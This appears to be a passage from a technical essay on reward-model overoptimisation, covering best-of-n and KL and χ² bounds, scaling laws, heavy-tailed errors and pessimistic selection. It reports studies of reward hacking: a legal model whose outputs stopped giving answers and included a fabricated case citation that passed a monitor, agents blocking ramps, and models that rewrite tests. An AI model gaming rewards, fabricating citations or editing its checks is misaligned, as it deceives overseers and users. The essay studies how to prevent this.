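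A small average error in the scores isn't enough either. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except on one output, which the original model produces once in a million samples and which the proxy overrates by 1. The root-mean-square error on the original model's outputs is then √(10⁻⁶) = 0.001, and an ordinary test set would probably not contain that output. An optimiser free to choose any output could still return it every time, which would raise the average error to 1.

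### How the error grows as the policy moves

The average error grows when the optimised policy gives more probability to outputs that the proxy overrates, whether those were rare or common under the original model. A limit on how far the policy moves therefore also limits the error. Let b(y) = s(y) − r(y) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the reward of y. The average overstatement under the new policy is

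Σ π(y) b(y) = Σ π₀(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)] · b(y)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(Σ π(y)²/π₀(y)) · √(Σ π₀(y) b(y)²)

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the original outputs. The first is √(1 + χ²), where

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies are the same. In the one-in-a-million example, a policy that always returns the rare output has 1 + χ² = 10⁶, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, exactly the error that occurs.

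For best-of-n, the first factor is at most √n. The method can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, which has probability at most nπ₀(y). The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is therefore at most n, and

Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) ≤ n Σ π(y) = n

With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and n = 64, the proxy can overstate the average reward of the selected outputs by at most 0.1 × √64 = 0.8. Using the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs, for which Wahi gives a formula, lowers the factor √n to n/√(2n − 1), or about √(n/2). The limit is then 0.57 for n = 64 and 0.15 for n = 4.

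A single bad output can cause nearly that much error. Suppose the original model produces it with probability 1/64, its true reward is 0.1, and the proxy gives it 0.9. All other outputs have a true reward and a proxy score of 0.8. The proxy's root-mean-square error on the original model's outputs is 0.8 × √(1/64) = 0.1. Best-of-64 returns the bad output whenever it is in the sample, which happens 63% of the time, so the proxy overstates the average true reward of the returned outputs by 0.51. That average is 0.36, compared with 0.79 for the original model.

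No better rate is possible without further assumptions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about 0.17 × √n times the reward model's error, which is 0.13 for an error of 0.1 and n = 64. The corresponding upper limit is 1.14. By the same reasoning as for the 2e bound, selecting by the proxy lowers the true reward by at most twice 0.57, compared with selecting by the true reward from the same samples. This limit is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

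χ² can be very large even when the KL divergence is modest. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to the one-in-a-million output and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, but χ² is about 10,000 and the bound on the error is 100 times the original one. The KL bound in terms of M stays valid because it uses the full range of the errors, including the error on the rare output. The χ² bound uses only their average size on ordinary outputs, which a developer can estimate, so it has to allow for large errors on rare ones.

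### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. A reasonable proxy can still have large errors on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows.

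One example is a traffic simulator in which an algorithm controls a few of the cars. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When the algorithm optimised for average speed, the cars it controlled blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps could not move.

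The correlation gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The standardised proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that has standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². It follows that

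true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ

with both gains in standard deviations. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate χ² from how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

Suppose the proxy scores follow a normal distribution and ρ is 0.9. Best-of-4 raises the proxy score by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59. Best-of-64 raises the proxy score by 2.34, but the guaranteed true gain is −0.10, so even a correlation of 0.9 can't rule out a loss. These guarantees describe the worst case. If the proxy and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution, the expected true gains are 0.93 for best-of-4 and 2.11 for best-of-64. The correlation is the same in both calculations, but the gains differ because the proxy's errors are distributed differently among the outputs it scores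 highest.

In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint made the true reward worse than at the start. For a language model, the true reward, measured by a larger reward model in place of human judgement, fell from 16.4 to 9.2. In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, the true reward fell from −72,600 to −599,000. Most of these environments were known examples of reward hacking, so the results don't indicate how often a correlated proxy fails.

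### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how an error's effect depends on where in the ranking it occurs. They assume that the true rewards of the original model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy misscores outputs without changing the overall distribution of scores. The tilted policy weights an output with proxy score u in proportion to exp(u/β), so when β is 0.1, the highest-scoring outputs get about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest-scoring ones. The KL divergence depends only on β, so different proxies can be compared at the same divergence.

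Their formula gives the following average true rewards, starting from an average of 0.50 for the original model.

| Proxy | Pairs ranked correctly | KL 0.15 | KL 1.30 | KL 2.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order reversed within the bottom half | 75% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order reversed within the top half | 75% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Order reversed within the bottom 90% | 19% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
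| Top and bottom tenths exchanged | 66% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The second and third proxies have the same accuracy, but at a divergence of 2.91 one achieves nearly the best possible result and the other barely improves on the original model. The fourth ranks only 19% of pairs correctly, yet it overtakes the third because it ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best outputs, and that ranking the top 10% correctly is nearly enough at moderate divergences.

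The last row needs qualifying because the exponential weight depends on the proxy score, not the true reward. A terrible output with a top proxy score therefore does more harm than misranking good outputs. The proxy has to be accurate about the outputs it scores highest, whether or not they are truly good. The theory also treats the proxy score as a function of true quality alone, but a real reward model may score two equally good answers differently because one is longer or uses a particular word.

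Experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit the theory. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on rewards from rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria that another model checks. To refine each rubric, a language model compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. On health prompts, the trained model won 22.4% of comparisons with a stronger model when the refinement used two good answers, and 26.5% when it used two excellent ones. With four varied pairs of excellent answers, it won 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which could have inflated the win rates, but scores on a separate benchmark with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.29 to 0.32 to 0.35.

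### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but it can be nearly useless for training. Razin and colleagues attribute this to low variance in the scores the reward model gives to the language model's own outputs. Policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning here, makes an output more likely if its score is above average. If all the likely outputs have almost the same score, the gradient is close to zero and the language model barely changes.

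As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. If the variance is low only because the reward model compresses all its scores, multiplying them by a large number solves the problem. Rescaling helps less when the model gives widely different scores to rare outputs but nearly equal scores to common ones. Different language models have different common outputs, so the same reward model can work well for training one and poorly for another.

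Training can be faster with an inaccurate reward model than with a more accurate one. The proof uses a reward model that scores one good output well above all the others, regardless of how it ranks the rest. Its accuracy can be as low as 2/k for k possible outputs, like the proxy with an accuracy of 0.2% described earlier. Training still moves quickly towards the good output, as long as the original model produces it reasonably often.

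To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on seven different rewards, all adjusted to the same scale. Five were learned reward models, one was the true reward, and one was a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but reduced its variance. This last reward was perfectly accurate but improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between a reward's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations exclude the true reward, and the researchers built one of the other six to combine high accuracy with low variance, so they probably understate the usual value of accuracy.

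Variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the model with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. For the first couple of passes in the main experiment, training on one of the learned reward models improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner, and Razin and colleagues warn that it can eventually fall.

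## What happens as a learned reward is optimised harder

Optimising a learned reward often improves the true reward at first and then makes it worse. Researchers call the second stage overoptimisation. Gans gives an example of it with only three outputs, in which the proxy is 0.6 times the true reward plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. The rare output C scores far above the others on that feature.

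| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy gives the worst output the highest score, yet it would pass most tests. On the original model's outputs, its correlation with the true reward is 0.88, and if we draw two different outputs at random, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time.

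Best-of-n returns C if at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise it returns A. The average true reward is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
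| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The early gain comes from avoiding B, which is already rarely selected by n = 4. After that, a larger n mainly raises the chance of drawing C, and from n = 19 the result is worse than taking a single random output. This decline doesn't show in the proxy score, which rises throughout. Between n = 4 and n = 100, the proxy score rises by 0.024 while the true reward drops by 0.378.

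Gans applies the example to training with a KL penalty. As the penalty weight β shrinks, the tilted policy also ends up always returning C, but it does better than best-of-n before reaching that point. Its average true reward peaks at 0.862, because C leads A by only 0.02 on the proxy and a small lead adds little weight. The size of the lead doesn't affect best-of-n, so its results would stay the same if the proxy gave C a score of 0.90, but the tilted policy's peak would drop to 0.762.

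### Measuring the curve with a synthetic judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment on this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Plotting a true reward curve takes far more human judgements than most researchers can pay for, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model.

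The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward improves at the start, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it.

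For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence, so a system whose gain peaks at a divergence of 4 loses all of it at 16. These divergences correspond to n ≈ 147 and n ≈ 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times this distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Best-of-n rarely gets far into the decline, because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way, since each step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

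Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They picked it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, and its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

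Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so the peak for one size could be predicted from the others. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, and a bigger reward model helped by lowering β. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data.

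In a brief test, a larger policy did not exploit the proxy's errors much sooner than a smaller one. The policies had 6 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a better level. The test covered only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

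KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to either raise or lower the gold score. In theory, the tilted policy gets the highest possible proxy score at any given divergence, so reinforcement learning here must have scored well below that maximum. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

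Similar curves appear when direct alignment methods train the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these curves well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic in the divergence. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

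### What a synthetic judge cannot show

The gold model in these experiments is itself a reward model with errors, and the experiments treat its scores as the truth. If the policy finds an answer that both the proxy and the gold model overrate, the gold score rises. Such answers could be common, because the proxies have the same architecture as the gold model and learn only from its labels. The same problem occurs with related translation metrics, when a second metric shows gains that human raters don't see. Human satisfaction might therefore peak before the gold score, and the data would not show it.

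The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human annotators disagree with one another and change their minds. Reward models trained on the same number of human labels may therefore be worse than these proxies.

A judge that scores one answer at a time also can't measure the effect of repetition. Mentioning a goblin in one ChatGPT answer may be charming, and each of a hundred such answers might deserve its good score, but someone who reads all hundred will probably be annoyed.

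For these reasons, I have more confidence in the shape of the curves, and in the finding that larger proxies and more data help, than in any particular location for the peak.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. A developer has M comparisons between responses and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The gain in average true reward is then at most

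σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit has two parts, which are proved separately. First, a policy that moves a divergence of K can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other responses, so the best possible policy picks the best of the relevant ones. The highest of N normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N) on average, which limits the policy's gain.

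If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ, and any divergence beyond about 7.6 brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by 14%, to 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

The theorem explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy score is the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy score then equals its expected true reward, so raising one raises the other and overoptimisation can't occur. A real reward model only approximates this expectation, so the decline must come from the approximation error.

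Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two fits, because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M over this range. Only the results for the larger proxies clearly favoured the square root. The experiment does rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which fitted much worse.

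Realistic noise in the labels, which reversed about a third of them, lowered the fit to around 95% or 96%. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so a developer can't infer from the curve what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve. They list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

### When the curve has a single peak

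The true reward could in principle rise and fall several times as optimisation gets stronger. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim that for best-of-n and similar methods it changes direction at most once. That leaves four possible shapes:

- The true reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
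- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls from the start.

Their theorem describes each output by its proxy rank u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and assumes that no two outputs have the same score. The original model's outputs are then spread evenly over the ranks. For best-of-n, the density at rank u is nuⁿ⁻¹, so a larger n moves probability smoothly towards higher ranks. The theorem requires that, for any two strengths of optimisation, the ratio of the stronger policy's density to the weaker one's increases with rank. The rate at which the log-density changes with strength must also increase with rank. Best-of-n meets both requirements.

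Khalaf and colleagues state the result too broadly, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. If the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.95, and 0 otherwise, its average under best-of-n is 0.3ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ. This is 0.55 at n = 1, 0.50 at n = 2, 0.62 at n = 6 and 0.36 at n = 20, so the curve changes direction twice.

The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself rises and then falls with proxy rank. Let r(u) be the average true reward at rank u, and let it rise up to rank c and fall after that. Integrating by parts shows that the average true reward f(n) changes with n at the rate

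f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) uⁿ |log u| du

Dividing by cⁿ turns uⁿ into (u/c)ⁿ without affecting the sign. As n grows, this factor shrinks below c, where r′ is positive, and grows above c, where r′ is negative. The positive part of the integral therefore gets smaller and the negative part gets larger, so f′ can change sign only once, from positive to negative. The three-output example follows this pattern, with true rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 from the lowest proxy rank to the highest.

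Under this condition, two facts about the proxy determine which shape the curve takes. The curve rises at first if the true reward is positively correlated with log u on the original model's outputs. It eventually falls if the true reward declines near the very top of the ranking. A proxy that is informative on average but wrong about the outputs it ranks highest must therefore produce a peak, though possibly at an n too large to reach in practice.

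The condition is harder to meet over many prompts. The curve for each prompt may have a single peak, but the average of several such curves can have more than one. If the proxy fails at n = 10 on medical questions and at n = 10,000 on coding questions, the average curve might dip and recover in between.

Khalaf and colleagues tested small proxies, with 44 million parameters, against a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward peaked and then collapsed. A single peak makes a good stopping point easy to find if some true scores are available.

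### Proxy errors with heavy tails

The simplest model of a proxy's errors treats them as random noise added to the true reward, and it doesn't produce a peak in the true reward. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the true reward and the noise are independent and normal. The expected true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy score, equal to the true reward's share of the total variance. If the true reward has variance 1 and the noise 0.25, a rise of 1 in the proxy score means an expected rise of 0.8 in the true reward. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but further optimisation never lowers it. Because the gold scores in their experiments did fall, the errors must have had some other form.

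Noise can make the true reward fall if its distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Suppose the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the proxy adds an independent error that exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for t of 1 or more. The expected true reward is 0.88 for an output with a proxy score of 3, 0.38 at a score of 10, and 0.04 at 100. An extreme score is almost certainly due to an extreme error, so it is weaker evidence of quality than a moderately high score. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the expected true reward is above 0.99 at a score of 3 and keeps rising.

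*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. If the proxy's errors have heavy tails, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score with no more true reward than the original model. Relaxing the penalty does let the optimal policy reach an arbitrarily high true reward when the errors have light tails.

A short calculation shows why. Let P(t) be the share of the original model's outputs with an error above t, and consider a policy that gives these outputs a small total probability q. This costs a KL divergence of roughly q log(1/P(t)) and raises the average proxy score by about qt. With a fixed divergence of D, the gain is therefore about

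D · t / log(1/P(t))

If the errors have a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the gain has no upper limit. With normal errors it grows like t², and the gain shrinks as t increases.

The error in the example above has a standard deviation of only 0.87 on the original model's outputs, but one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such outputs a probability of 1% has a divergence of about 0.15 and raises the average proxy score by about 10. Another policy with the same divergence can give a probability of 0.43% to outputs with errors above a million, which adds about 4,300. With normal errors, a divergence of 0.15 can't raise the average error by more than 0.55 standard deviations. If the errors are independent of the true reward, outputs with extreme errors are no better than average, so the true reward doesn't improve at all. The χ² bound does reflect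 the danger, since the first of these policies has a χ² of about 100,000.

Training may not find such a policy, even though one exists. Best-of-n would need around a billion draws to produce one of the outputs with an error above 1,000, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. If the errors are independent, the true reward also falls back only to its starting level, not below it. The result can be worse than the original model only if the overrated outputs are also worse than average, as C is in the three-output example.

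Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. Ordinary overoptimisation can still happen when errors are light-tailed. In the three-output example, the true reward collapses even though the proxy is never off by more than 0.28.

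### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. During training, the average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

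Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The model was told to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still gave an answer, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training. This sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse, and on a smaller test set the share of given answers that were right fell.

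The length limit may explain much of this. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, but the proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within the limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit probably cut them off before they were finished. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish truncation from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

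How bad the result looks depends on the choice of true criterion. Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and it stayed close to zero throughout training. The paper's test results imply that this score fell from about 0.10 to 0.03. A lawyer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer this score, and would see a nearly useless model get slightly worse.

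Accuracy did not rise early in the checkpoints either. On a set of 84 questions, it was 50.0% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44.0% after 30 and 33.3% after 45. Sahoo and Shenk compare this with the curves of Gao and colleagues, but it looks more like a fall from the start. That makes sense because a learned reward model usually starts out somewhat related to quality, while this proxy had no such relation built in. The logged divergence was only 0.007 at step 45. If that were the divergence over whole responses, it could change the chance of a right answer by at most 6 percentage points, so the logged figure is probably an average per token, unless much of the drop is due to chance.

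The study also shows how monitoring can fail. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score could no longer distinguish between them. A second check did no better, because it tested whether citations had a plausible format and not whether the cases existed. All 12 case names it found in the trained model's responses to the smaller test set passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times.

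This result comes from one model, one training run and a deliberately crude reward, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to learned reward models. But more careful automatic rewards have the same kind of gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that unit tests and mathematics checkers are also proxies, even though they seem objective. A checker that tests only the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A model that can edit files can also rewrite the tests.

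## Methods that keep proxy and true performance together

A developer with a flawed proxy can limit how far optimising it changes the system, improve the proxy, or add a second criterion for choosing outputs. Each approach controls a different source of error and fails under different conditions.

### A KL penalty

The best policy under a KL penalty is the tilted policy described earlier. To derive it, define

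π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

Σ π(y) s(y) − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the optimum. Developers often apply the penalty token by token. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a typical set-up in which every token gets a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model, and the reward model adds its score at the last token.

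The formula also shows why β can't correct the proxy. For any two outputs a and b,

π_β(a)/π_β(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((s(a) − s(b))/β)

Every value of β therefore raises the odds of the output with the higher proxy score, even if that output is worse. In the three-output example by Gans, the worst output, C, scores 0.02 higher on the proxy than the best, A. The odds of C against A are 0.04 in the original model, 0.11 at β = 0.02 and 2.2 at β = 0.005. A larger β limits this increase but leaves more probability on the mediocre output B. Even the best β gives less than the 0.9 that always returning A would give.

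A KL penalty assumes that the proxy is reliable as long as the trained model stays close to the original. This assumption fails most clearly when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty improved the true reward no more than stopping training early did.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an extra divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. The starting level depends on how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt, which a developer would have to estimate.

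### A χ² penalty

The KL penalty can stay small even when training makes a rare output common. In the earlier example, where an output's probability rises from one in a million to 10%, the penalty is only 0.11 when β = 0.1. If training subtracts β/2 times the χ² divergence instead, the penalty is about 500.

The best policy under a χ² penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β)

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight on an output now grows linearly with its proxy score instead of exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, an output's probability can rise at most 11-fold, whereas the limit under a KL penalty is about 22,000-fold. In the three-output example, the average true reward peaks at 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the KL penalty and 0.844 for best-of-n.

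*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the proxy is wrong because the data never covered two rare outputs. The version here uses 100 comparisons.

| Output | Original probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Terrible | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 49% | 0 | 0 |

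There is a 13% chance that neither rare output appears in the 100 comparisons. In that case, the data fit this proxy and the true reward equally well. No method can learn from such data to prefer the excellent output, but a good method should at least favour the adequate one. The original model has an average true reward of 0.255, and the two penalties change it as follows.

| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
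|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.415 | 0.490 |
| 0.10 | 0.201 | 0.483 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.470 |
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.433 |

The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so it is fairer to compare them with each at its best β. The KL penalty then reaches 0.418 and the χ² penalty 0.490. The penalties differ more in how much performance they lose when β is poorly chosen. Huang and colleagues use a more complicated construction to show that the KL approach can fail for every β.

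A guarantee for the χ² penalty follows from the earlier bound on the proxy's average error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on the original model's outputs, π* any policy we would like to match, and C = Σ π*(y)²/π₀(y), which is one plus its χ² divergence. The proxy underrates π* by at most ε√C on average. It can overrate the trained policy by more, but the penalty grows faster than this error, so the overstatement minus the penalty is at most ε²/(2β) + β/2. Since the trained policy has the highest penalised proxy score,

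regret against π* ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

Setting β = ε/√C reduces the right-hand side to 2ε√C. In the example, ε is 0.1 and C is 2 for the policy that always returns the adequate output, so the bound is 0.28. The actual regret is 0.02. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that no method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4 when C is at least 16, so the χ² penalty is within a constant factor of the best possible.

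The guarantee is useful only for policies that the original model covers well. For a policy that always returns a one-in-a-million output, C is a million and the bound is 200, even though rewards never exceed 1. The best β also depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea in training by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO scores an output as β log z, where z is the output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model. Their method, χPO, replaces this score with β(z + log z), which amounts to applying both penalties. Its guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared answers come from the original model, and that the language model can represent the optimal policy. No method can offer the same kind of guarantee if preferences can be cyclic, with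 people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

One experiment tested χPO on summaries written by a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and performance was measured by win rate.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

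At the standard setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. The evidence therefore supports χPO as protection against bad settings rather than as a way to improve peak performance. χPO also did not eliminate overoptimisation, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.5 points between one pass and four.

### Pessimistic selection

A system can also apply the χ² penalty when it chooses among samples, without any training. The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* draws N outputs and uses their proxy scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a sample of outputs and returns the first one it accepts, where the probability of accepting an output y is proportional to its weight max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β). Outputs with very high proxy scores are more likely to be accepted, but the algorithm doesn't search the whole sample for the highest-scoring one.

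In best-of-n, a larger n makes the sample more likely to contain a good output, but also more likely to contain one that the proxy scores far too highly. Pessimistic selection controls caution separately, through β, and a larger N only brings the result closer to the intended policy. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as N grows, although actual performance that starts above the guaranteed level can fall towards it.

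On some problems, even with the best n, the regret of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), where ε is the proxy's error, while the regret of pessimistic selection shrinks in proportion to ε. If the proxy's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee improves by a factor of 100 for best-of-n and 1,000 for pessimistic selection. Best-of-n matches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the policy it is compared against doesn't raise any single output's probability too much.

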